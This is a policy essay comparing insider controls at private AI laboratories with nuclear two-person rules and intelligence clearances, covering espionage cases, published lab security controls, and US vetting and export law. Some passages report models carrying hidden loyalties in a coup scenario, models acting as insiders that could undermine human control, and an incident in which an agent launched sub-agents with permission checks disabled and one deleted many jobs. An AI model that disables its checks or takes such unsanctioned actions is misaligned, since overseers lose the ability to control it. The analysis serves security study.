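# Insider controls at private AI laboratories without state authority and under race pressure

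## What protects nuclear weapons and state secrets from insiders

An insider control is any measure meant to stop people an organisation has chosen to trust from misusing their access, to detect the misuse or to punish it. Locks and firewalls keep strangers out, but they do little about an engineer with a valid badge. At an AI laboratory, meaning a private company that develops the most capable AI models, an insider is anyone with authorised access to the company's models, code or premises, from a junior engineer to the chief executive.

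Since the 1940s, the United States has guarded its nuclear weapons and secrets against its own staff through statute, security clearances, official and military discipline, and criminal penalties. This combination, state custody, is the obvious model for anyone who wants AI laboratories to guard their systems better. But laboratories' insider controls are company policies, their staff often own company stock, and they face race pressure, the incentive to drop or weaken a control because the delay it causes helps a competitor.

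The most obvious thing for an insider to steal from a laboratory is a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run the model. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, covers a harder case, in which the insider doesn't need to steal anything. It considers AI that outperforms the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. A leader with such systems could replace staff with AI that obeys only him, and so would not need the support of the soldiers and officials on whom every past coup depended. He could have hidden loyalties trained into one generation of models, which would then build them into the next, or he could keep the strongest capabilities to himself. Forethought counts the heads of AI projects among the people most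 likely to attempt such a coup, along with heads of state and military officials, and recommends security that holds even against senior executives. It also concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to power, though not government oversight, which no company can end alone. The argument is about capabilities that AI lacked in April 2025, and nobody has yet attempted such a coup. If it is even roughly right, a laboratory has to guard against its own leaders as well as its staff.

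### The four supports of state custody

Federal statutes give officials the power to make rules that bind other people. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 puts information about the design of nuclear weapons under federal control, no matter who holds it. The National Security Act of 1947, as amended, charges the Director of National Intelligence with protecting intelligence sources and methods.

A clearance is a government decision, made after a background investigation, that a person may have access to classified material. It is separate from the decision to hire. A defence contractor can offer a physicist a job at any salary, but it cannot grant her a clearance.

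Discipline governs conduct at work. A civil servant who breaks a security rule can lose their access, pay or job. A member of the armed forces who disobeys a lawful regulation commits an offence even if no harm follows, and cannot avoid punishment by resigning. Criminal penalties also apply after people leave, and for espionage they can include life imprisonment and in some cases death.

These supports make up for one another's weaknesses. Clearance investigators sometimes misjudge people. Discipline catches small lapses by the people they judged correctly. The threat of dismissal will not deter someone about to flee with a hard drive, which leaves only the threat of prison.

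### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The rule that no one may be alone with a nuclear weapon relies on all four supports. The chain of authority begins with the President, who alone may order the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) ("surety" is the military's word for the safety, security and control of these weapons). The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, a civilian official, approves the safety rules for every weapon system. For land-based missiles, the Secretary of Defense then directs the Air Force to put those rules into effect, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023).

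Under those rules, at least two authorised people must be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific rule allows an exception. Each must know the task well enough to notice a wrong or unauthorised step. The rules apply in war as well as in peace.

In a missile launch control centre, two certified officers are on duty together, and one may sleep. Both must be awake when the container for authenticators, the material that proves an order genuine, is unlocked and not empty, and when anyone else is in the room. The Air Force makes an exception to the rule on visitors for the wing commander and a few other senior officers, but only if the visitor holds a reliability certification, is the squadron's only visitor, does not know the current unlock codes and has never had access to studies of how an unauthorised launch might happen. Both officers must authenticate an order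 before they act on it. No individual or courier team may hold a combination of codes that would reveal what a launch requires. If only one control centre sends a launch command, a timer of at least thirty minutes gives the other centres a chance to notice and block it.

Some protections are built into the equipment. *Two-man rule*, an entry on the nuclear command reference site President and the Bomb, explains that crews in silo control centres must turn two keys placed too far apart for one person to reach both in time. Other protections restrict people because of what they know. The Department of Defense bars anyone with the Energy Department's "Sigma 14" access, which covers ways a weapon might be open to deliberate unauthorised use, from any two-person team that could get near a weapon.

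Having a second person present is only useful if that person is reliable. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual amended in 2022, leaves the decision on who qualifies to a certifying official in the military chain of command, who weighs a security investigation, medical and personnel files, drug tests, technical skill and a personal interview. Candidates must be US citizens and hold a clearance, according to President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42*. The most sensitive posts require eligibility for Top Secret material and the others for Secret, with a new investigation every five years. Some criteria concern character, including emotional stability, "allegiance to the United States" and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty", according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained*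 (2025), a guide for job seekers.

A more senior reviewing official must also screen the certifying official before he or she starts. If a post must be filled before the full investigation is finished, the department allows an interim certificate, but two people on interim certificates may not form a team.

Monitoring continues after certification. The certifying official must observe each person often, and everyone in the programme must report anything that bears on their own or others' reliability. People whose work keeps them out of routine view must agree to let officials check their medical, police, employment and credit records. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) requires every certified service member to take a drug test each calendar year.

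The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), as amended in 2022, defines a violation as a lone person in a "no-lone zone" having the opportunity to tamper with a weapon or a critical component, whether or not he touched it. Anyone who detects a violation must report it. Being briefly out of sight is not a violation if it gives no such opportunity, so a team member may use a lavatory inside the zone alone.

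A certifying official can suspend a person from nuclear duties for three months at a time, up to a year, without accusing them of anything. For permanent removal, the Department of Defense requires written reasons within fifteen working days and a review by the senior official, and the result stays on the person's record. The Energy Department runs a parallel Human Reliability Program. *Human Reliability Program*, an entry in the legal database vLex, describes a hearing at which officials revoke or restore a certificate. These procedures protect staff from arbitrary decisions by superiors, and they probably make it easier to report a colleague, since a report alone does not end a career.

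Military members who breach the two-person requirements can face court-martial as well as administrative steps. The original March 2020 text of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) made such a breach a violation of Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. The opening of the 2022 version no longer includes that clause, but a court-martial remains possible because Article 92 also covers dereliction of duty.

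Commanders are also held responsible for their units. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that after one incident the Air Force relieved four senior officers of command, disciplined other personnel and withdrew a bomb wing's certification for its wartime mission. The details match the August 2007 flight in which a B-52 carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana while everyone involved believed the warheads were dummies. Successive crews had skipped the checks that would have shown the warheads were real, which suggests that people can stop following even a rule with full legal backing once the work becomes routine.

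The Air Force may not loosen the missile safety rules or "unilaterally change" them. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Studies, Operational Safety Reviews and Safety Rules* (2023) lists the members of the surety group that proposes changes. The permanent voting members come from the commands that operate and maintain the weapons, the Air Force's security and nuclear policy staffs, and two bodies outside the Air Force, the Energy Department and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The chair votes only to break a tie. The Air Force's chief of safety signs off on the group's proposal, and the Under Secretary then approves it. Until the Under Secretary does, no unit may carry out nuclear operations with the weapon system the rules cover.

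A commander may depart from a specific safety rule in an emergency but must report the departure. An exercise does not count as an emergency for the two-person requirement, and no emergency permits anyone to fire a weapon without an authenticated order.

The military also cares about speed. The U.S. Air Force presents its 2024 reliability manual as a simplification that lets officials decide more efficiently, and it invites commanders who find that the text impedes their mission to contact headquarters. The military differs from a private company in who hears the complaint, because a squadron commander who finds a control too slow has to persuade someone at headquarters who does not run a squadron.

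The nuclear controls leave a large gap by design, because none of them requires a second person to agree with the President's launch order. The surety standards exist to prevent a launch except when "competent authority" directs it, and the highest such authority is the President. Dozens of rules make sure that his order, and only his, reaches the weapon. This makes them an awkward precedent for the threat that Forethought describes. A laboratory that copied the nuclear rules and put its chief executive in the President's place would have a strong defence against a rogue engineer and none against the chief executive. The President at least answers to voters, courts and a Congress that can remove him.

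### Compartmented intelligence

Intelligence agencies cannot post a second person beside every reader of a document, so they limit how much each reader sees. Executive Order 13526, signed by President Obama in 2009, sets three conditions for access to classified information: a favourable decision on the person's eligibility, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know the particular material. The Director of National Intelligence adds separate compartments for intelligence that would expose a source or a method. For each compartment, a person needs an official's approval, a briefing and a further signed agreement, and may read the material only in an accredited room.

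If someone breaches the rules, the agency can withdraw their access the same day, and dismissal and prosecution can follow. Agency heads can make limited exceptions for individuals, but they cannot abolish the system. The President sets the general conditions for access, and the Director of National Intelligence sets the standards for compartments. The executive order names the few officials who may create a special access programme, a similar closed category used heavily by the military.

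Compartments slow work down, including the state's. In 2004 the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 blamed the habit of "need to know" for keeping agencies from combining their information, and urged them to share more. Agencies then gave more people access to more information. They had good reason to, but the change also increased what a single disloyal employee could reach.

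### Where state custody failed

State custody has a long record of failure, and four American cases show how long an insider can last inside it.

| Insider | Position | Began | Came to light | Time undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames | CIA officer in Soviet counterintelligence | April 1985 | February 1994 | almost nine years |
| Robert Hanssen | FBI counterintelligence agent | 1979 | February 2001 | about 21 years, with pauses |
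| Edward Snowden | Systems administrator, contractor to the National Security Agency | mid-2012 | June 2013 | under a year |
| Jack Teixeira | Technology specialist, Massachusetts Air National Guard | early 2022 | April 2023 | more than a year |

Ames sold the Soviet Union the names of the CIA's agents there, and Moscow executed at least ten of them. He paid cash for a $540,000 house, far beyond a government salary, and passed CIA polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. The Justice Department's inspector general noted in a 2003 review that Hanssen never had to take a polygraph in 25 years at the FBI. For years, investigators pursued an innocent CIA officer instead of Hanssen. The FBI identified him only after it bought part of his file from a former Russian intelligence officer.

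Snowden and Teixeira were support staff who maintained computer systems, which gave them access to material they had no reason to read. In October 2011, President Obama ordered agencies to set up insider-threat programmes. According to the House intelligence committee, Snowden began copying files in bulk months later. The National Security Agency did not catch him before he flew to Hong Kong, and since 2013 he has lived in Russia, out of reach of American prosecutors. He calls himself a whistleblower, and in 2020 a federal appeals court held that the telephone-records collection he exposed was unlawful. Insider controls do not distinguish between spies and employees with legitimate grievances unless they are designed to.

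Teixeira posted secret documents to an online chat group. The Air Force's inspector general found in 2023 that members of his unit had known of several suspicious incidents and that some had deliberately kept the full story from security officials. They did so despite a duty to report backed by clearances, discipline and criminal law.

This list does not provide a failure rate because it includes only people who were found, and nobody can count the spies who were never caught or the employees whom the rules deterred. All four cases concern information. Anyone who wants to misuse a warhead has to act where it sits, beside a second person, but an insider can take a copy of a document out of the building while the original stays in the safe, and the loss may go unnoticed for years. Model weights are files, so on this point a laboratory's problem is closer to that of the intelligence agencies,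 which have a worse record than the missile crews.

### Technique and authority

Each of these controls consists of a technique and an authority. The technique is a procedure, such as requiring two people at the console, splitting codes, interviewing people before giving them access, not pairing two newcomers, or denying access to the weapon to those who have studied how to defeat it. The authority is whatever makes people follow the procedure even when they want to get around it.

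A company can copy nearly all of the techniques in the nuclear manuals, some almost word for word, because few of them need a government. It can require two engineers to approve any copy of the model weights, divide the keys between departments, and make staff report lapses.

A company does not have the state's authority to make disobedience an offence or grant a clearance. It can get by consent some of what the state gets by command, and the state itself sometimes relies on consent. Staff in the reliability programme agree to the inspection of their records, and the Department of Defense brings contractors' employees into the programme through contract terms. Consent is more useful to the state than it would be to a laboratory, because someone who refuses the Pentagon's terms cannot work on American nuclear weapons anywhere else, while an engineer who refuses a laboratory's terms may find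 similar work at a competitor.

The biggest difference is who can relax the two-person rule. The Air Force needs approval from an official outside its own ranks. The executives and directors who can change a laboratory's internal rules can drop the requirement on their own, unless a law, a contract or an outside party prevents it.

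## What AI laboratories do against insiders now

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires a second employee to approve any employee's request for access to model weights. This two-person requirement is one of ten security controls listed in an appendix to the company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. The Air Force also requires the second person to watch what the first does, but the published description of Anthropic's control requires only approval. Anthropic withheld part of that description on public safety grounds, so the real procedure may be stricter.

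The ten controls belong to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard Anthropic put into force in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the standard is meant to prevent the theft of model weights and make the models harder to use for catastrophic harm.

### Ten controls on the weights

Many of the ten controls guard against an outsider who has stolen an employee's login but do less against the employee. The last column of the table is an inference from how each control works.

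| Control | How it works | Effect on an insider with a valid login |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound bandwidth limits | The network caps how fast data can leave sensitive systems | Slows a copy and gives others time to notice |
| Second-person approval | A colleague must approve access to weights | Forces the insider to deceive or recruit someone |
| Software allowlisting | Staff devices run only approved programs | Blocks home-made copying tools |
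| Hardware security keys | Login needs a physical token that works only on the genuine site | Little, since the insider owns a token |
| Device authorisation | Only approved company machines can log in | Rules out a private laptop |
| Cloud storage restrictions | The system refuses to write weights to storage outside the company's perimeter | Closes the simplest way out |
| Hourly re-authentication | Holders of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour | Little, since the insider can log in again |
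| Network segmentation | Barriers separate systems of different sensitivity | Stops staff from reaching weights through a less guarded system |
| Central monitoring | Software searches activity logs for unusual patterns | Helps if the theft looks different from ordinary work |
| Network location rules | Systems refuse sensitive operations from unapproved locations | Little, if the insider works from an approved one |

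The bandwidth limit protects large files much better than small secrets. If a set of weights took up two terabytes and the network let out ten megabytes a second, a full copy would take more than two days. But a description of a new training method might fit on a page, and an engineer could memorize it.

Anthropic published a second Risk Report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, found that it contained the same number of controls and that caveats on six of them were blacked out, with no indication of which six.

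All ten controls rest on Anthropic's own policy, and no American statute requires any of them, so Anthropic could change the list at any time. Earlier editions of the policy had fixed lists of required controls, which Anthropic came to consider too rigid and dropped.

### Closed projects and open code at OpenAI

OpenAI has published less about its security, and much of what outsiders know comes from the press. In 2025 the company tightened a system called "tenting", which resembles the compartments used by intelligence agencies. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that only staff whom OpenAI has formally "read in" to a project can see or discuss it, and that this applies to senior staff too. The article also reports fingerprint scans and isolated offline systems for sensitive projects. Tenting frustrated some teams and slowed their work together. OpenAI told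 the Financial Times that it was investing heavily in security and privacy, and denied that it was reacting to any particular breach.

OpenAI's own December 2025 account is more general. According to a summary in Particle.news' *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Risk in Next Models*, it mentions stricter controls on access and outbound data, hardened infrastructure and comprehensive monitoring. No American law requires OpenAI to keep its projects apart, scan fingerprints or take systems offline. The company alone decides which projects to isolate and who has access to them.

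Other parts of the company were much more open. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, according to a 2026 report republished by NDTV. Anyone with access to the code, they said, could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred a thief, but an AI agent can now search it. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and on Slack, its workplace chat system. Three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as sandboxes, the closed environments where researchers test new models. Some staff had warned for years that management put speed ahead of security.

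OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository holds neither the model weights nor all of the company's code. It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. In August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure, according to another person familiar with the matter.

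The two accounts are compatible, because the five people describe what an ordinary engineer could see, while tenting covers selected projects. Some of what they describe is also in the past. But an insider can learn a good deal from the code around a closed project, and it is unclear from these sources how much of that code is still in the shared repository.

Neither tents nor limits on weights protect spoken conversations, the alleged target in a criminal case from autumn 2026. On 30 September OpenAI found a recording device in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested one of its engineers, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations, as The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported. The room had no security camera when the device was planted, but cameras elsewhere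 in the office recorded the engineer near the room nearly a dozen times that month. OpenAI said that it had used its own models to study the device and trace it to him, that it had fired him, and that it had no sign that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool for employees to look up which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He had not been tried when these reports appeared.

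If the charge is right, the engineer planted a recorder in the room where executives talk, and OpenAI found it within days. The FBI took much longer to detect Hanssen's spying, though a planted device is easier to detect than the secret copying of a file.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual measure of a laboratory's security is a five-level scale for protecting model weights, published in 2024 by RAND, an American research organisation. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop.

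- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professional hackers who look for easy targets and make a moderate effort.
- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insider threats.
- Level 4 stops most standard operations by the leading state cyber agencies.
- Level 5 could plausibly stop most of the operations to which the best of those agencies give top priority.

RAND's level 3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 have similar names but belong to different scales. RAND's levels grade security by the kinds of attacker it can stop, while Anthropic's combine security with limits on what users can do with a model.

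*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading companies at roughly RAND's level 3, with some of Anthropic's measures closer to level 4. One of these, software allowlisting, is a level 4 measure. Anthropic's bandwidth limits only partly meet level 4, which requires limits in the hardware, because Anthropic applies them in the network. These ratings are one writer's judgement from public documents, and no auditor has certified them.

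Google DeepMind uses the same scale to set targets. The 2025 edition of its framework recommends a RAND level for each threshold of dangerous capability, with level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations reflect the protection the company thinks a model would need, and they don't show how it protects its models today.

Two break-ins suggest that level 3 overstates the security of at least some systems. In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used a rival AI model to get into ChatGPT accounts belonging to OpenAI employees, and from there into the shared code repository, according to NDTV. In late October another start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic acknowledged that the data included business contacts and basic user account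 records. Neither firm claimed to have reached model weights, which RAND's levels concern. But a small security firm has far fewer resources than a criminal syndicate, and an outsider who takes over an employee's account temporarily has that employee's access.

### Whom the controls leave out

Anthropic says its ASL-3 standard covers "unsophisticated insiders" but not sophisticated ones, or state programmes that target the company through new kinds of attack or by recruiting its staff. Defending against these, it says, "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* repeats the exclusion and states that no developer of the most advanced models meets the higher bar.

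The word "sophisticated" is misleading here, because Anthropic's definition depends on access, not skill. It covers any insider who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. An engineer who maintains the servers that run Claude qualifies even if she knows nothing about espionage, while an expert hacker in the sales department without such access does not. Snowden, who maintained computer systems, would fall into the excluded class.

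Anthropic's controls apply even to the people who can most easily take the weights. An engineer who works with them still needs a colleague's approval and is subject to the bandwidth limit, but Anthropic does not claim that these controls would stop such a person. Anthropic is usually placed at RAND's level 3, which is probably too generous on insiders, because that level covers insider threats without an exception for people who work with the weights.

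Anthropic's definition also leaves unclear whether cloud providers' staff count as insiders, outside attackers or neither. Customers can use Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and some of those companies' staff may be able to reach the machines that process the weights.

OpenAI's framework uses broader language, requiring safeguards to be robust to "malicious actors (either internal or external)", a passage quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). The phrase covers anyone inside the company and doesn't distinguish a careless clerk from an agent of a foreign state. The sentence therefore excludes neither, but it doesn't specify how much protection OpenAI would give against either. A separate clause requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached OpenAI's highest risk level,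 "Critical", or are expected to, whether or not OpenAI releases them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds the details of those safeguards vague or missing.

The part of Google DeepMind's framework that Delaney and colleagues cite deals with internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. The insider in this case is the model. This second meaning of "insider" has spread because an AI agent at a laboratory can hold many of an employee's permissions.

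An incident can involve both kinds of insider, an employee and an AI agent. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case in which an employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent made a mistake, but has no record to confirm this. Later that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced wider monitoring of internal agents and controls to stop employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker safeguards, which is easier than stopping employees who do so on purpose.

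Contractors are another gap. About 50,000 people rated or wrote material for Anthropic's models through outside vendors, and only the vendors had vetted them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that in April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few of these contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it and said the contractors had not reached any weights, but for many purposes being able to use a dangerous model is as good as having its weights.

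According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its security framework, recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive and mentions RAND's level 4. Forethought describes the same threat. The ASL-3 standard that Anthropic itself applies falls well short of that recommendation.

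### What the law asks for

The laws that mention insider threats mainly require laboratories to document their plans. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework covering how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties" and how they manage catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has largely the same text. Developers must follow their published frameworks, but neither law sets a minimum standard for them, as Delaney and colleagues point out. A laboratory could therefore comply by promising little and doing it, but would break the law if it promised a second approver and quietly skipped the approval. This gives Anthropic's published controls some legal force for as long as they stay in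 its framework.

European law goes further. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can show that they comply. Signatories, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, commit to protecting against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models. They must also describe all their security measures to the European AI Office, which oversees these rules. The commitment has no exception for staff who work with weights, and the AI Office would have to judge whether Anthropic's exclusion is compatible with it.

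Delaney and colleagues want laboratories to report much more about insiders, including how many people hold each level of access and how often staff break security rules. They recommend sending this to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public list of safeguards would help the insiders those safeguards are meant to stop. The same reasoning explains Anthropic's redactions, and it means that for now outsiders have to rely on a laboratory's own account for much of what they know about its security.

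Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities* that states pose threats no single company can address. Drawing on interviews with more than 20 experts in industry and government, they call for tamper-proof hardware to hold model weights, classified warnings from government to laboratories, and staff vetting designed for access to sensitive AI. They disclose that some of them work for a company that sells security testing to laboratories and could profit if others adopted parts of this advice. Of these proposals, vetting most directly concerns insiders, and it is also where a private employer's powers differ most from the state's.

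## Vetting staff: what a private employer may ask

Laboratories already vet their staff. Anthropic has recruited from the American intelligence services for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own employees, and it describes its vetting as strict (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). In the filing that preceded its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more of them. It also warned that governments and competitors might pressure employees after they joined.

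Employment law limits how strictly a private company can vet its staff. Legislators wrote it mainly to protect applicants from prying or prejudiced employers, and rarely considered employers whose engineers can copy something dangerous.

### How the government decides on a clearance

A person can apply for a clearance only when a federal agency needs to give them classified information. The applicant fills in a questionnaire, Standard Form 86, which covers ten years of addresses and jobs as well as relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, arrests, drug use and some mental health conditions. A knowingly false answer is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

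Investigators check the answers against police, court, credit and intelligence records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know her, such as neighbours, colleagues and former spouses. Gekker and colleagues point out that a commercial background check typically covers only criminal records and past employment.

Government adjudicators then apply the thirteen guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), which the Director of National Intelligence issued in December 2016 and which took effect in June 2017. The guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and misuse of computers. Each lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. Unpaid debts count against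 an applicant, for example, but less so if she lost her job and has kept to a repayment plan. Adjudicators weigh the whole person rather than calculating a score, and they resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security, so they can turn down someone who has done nothing wrong.

Most clearances involve no polygraph. The CIA, the National Security Agency and some other agencies require one, with mixed results. Aldrich Ames, for example, passed two while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

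When the government refuses someone a security clearance, the applicant normally gets written reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal inside the executive branch. The courts offer little beyond that. The Navy denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a Trident submarine base, because of his criminal record, his failure to disclose some of it and his past drinking, and he lost his job. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears civil servants' appeals could not review the merits of that denial. It wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance". Judges will still consider whether an agency followed its own procedures, and the Supreme Court has left room for constitutional claims. But several federal appeals courts have applied *Egan* even to claims that a denial was discriminatory. A private employer accused of discrimination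 has to defend its reasons before a judge or jury.

### What the law stops a laboratory from asking

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm for a background report. The employer must tell the applicant in a separate document and get her written consent. If it intends to reject her because of the report, it must first give her a copy.

California, where most of the leading American laboratories have their headquarters, has the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, which also requires an employer to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry and lets the applicant ask for a copy of the report whatever the employer decides. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 Just Security article by two export-control researchers, cites Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. Lyons argued that these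 rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

This obstacle is smaller than it sounds, because most of the California act covers reports by outside agencies. A company that uses its own investigators avoids much of the act, though it must usually give the applicant copies of any public records the investigators collect. This gives a laboratory one legal reason to hire former intelligence officers rather than a screening firm.

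Polygraphs are almost entirely off limits. The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or even suggesting a lie detector test, and from penalising anyone who refuses one. California also bars private employers from demanding a test as a condition of employment.

California's Fair Chance Act bars employers with five or more staff from asking about convictions before they make a conditional offer. To withdraw the offer over a conviction, the employer must weigh the offence, how long ago it happened and the duties of the job, then give the applicant written notice and at least five business days to reply. Even after an offer, employers may not ask about most arrests that did not lead to a conviction.

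Two federal laws restrict how employers may use nationality. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by national origin, meaning where a person or their ancestors came from. Section 1324b of Title 8 of the US Code bans discrimination by citizenship status in hiring and firing. It protects only citizens, nationals, most permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum, so a researcher on a temporary work visa can sue under Title VII but cannot bring a citizenship claim under section 1324b.

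### Deemed exports, General Motors and SpaceX

Companies that handle sensitive technology often assume that export law requires them to hire only citizens. They have misunderstood a rule that concerns access.

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, treat an employer's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". If an engineer in San Francisco shows a controlled design to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, that counts as an export to China, and the company may need a licence first. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations contain a similar rule for weapons.

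The deemed-export rule does not cover permanent residents because the regulations' definition of a foreign person leaves out citizens, permanent residents and anyone else whom section 1324b protects. Export rules therefore do not restrict access for the people whom employers may not reject on citizenship grounds. The OpenAI engineer arrested over the hidden recorder was a Saudi citizen and a permanent resident, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*, so the deemed-export rule would not have kept any technology from him.

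The Justice Department has acted against two companies that got this wrong. *Justice Department Secures Agreement with General Motors* announced a settlement in April 2023. Until at least September 2021, GM had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport to be employed. For almost two years it had also merged its export check with its check on permission to work, so new non-citizen staff had to show documents the law did not require. GM paid $365,000 in civil penalties and agreed to train its staff, separate the two checks and accept monitoring.

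The US Department of Justice sued SpaceX in August 2023. According to the department's *Justice Department Sues SpaceX for Discriminating Against Asylees and Refugees in Hiring*, the company discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying between 2018 and 2022, and refused to hire them, claiming that export law left it no choice. The jobs included cook and barista as well as rocket engineer. No judge ruled on the allegations. A federal judge in Texas halted the case in November 2023 because he thought the appointment of the administrative judges who hear such cases was probably unconstitutional, and the department moved to drop it in February 2025, under a new administration.

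The department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) advises employers to check export status only for staff whose jobs involve controlled items, and to keep that check separate from the one on permission to work. A laboratory could follow this advice and still restrict who sees a controlled file, but it could not advertise for citizens only.

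### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

For two weeks in June 2026, the Commerce Department used the deemed-export rule against a laboratory's own staff. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

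*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5 and feared that attackers could use it in cyber operations. The worry was apparently about users, in which case the order shut out Anthropic's foreign staff as a side effect.

The legal basis was new. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or code was transferred. A bill to give the department power over remote access was pending in Congress. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing among other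 things that the department had exceeded its authority.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June the department lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Nothing prevents a similar letter about another model. According to reporting that Just Security cites, administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American laboratories from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after industry objected.

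The episode also shows that such an order changes little about hiring. It made access depend on a licence but set no rules on whom Anthropic could employ. Because "foreign person" excludes permanent residents, the order gave the company no grounds for rejecting them.

### Who can open the exceptions

Lawyers sometimes say that the security exceptions in these laws apply only when a statute, an executive order or a government contract requires the vetting. The statutory texts partly support this.

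| Law | What it restricts | Exception that depends on the government | Exception open to a laboratory on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 U.S.C. 1324b | Hiring or firing by citizenship status | A law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it | Preferring a citizen to an equally qualified non-citizen |
| Title VII | Decisions based on national origin, race, colour, religion or sex | The person fails a requirement of a security programme under a federal statute or executive order | None for security |
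| Employee Polygraph Protection Act | Lie detector tests | Federal agencies may test staff of defence and intelligence contractors | Requesting a test while investigating a specific loss |
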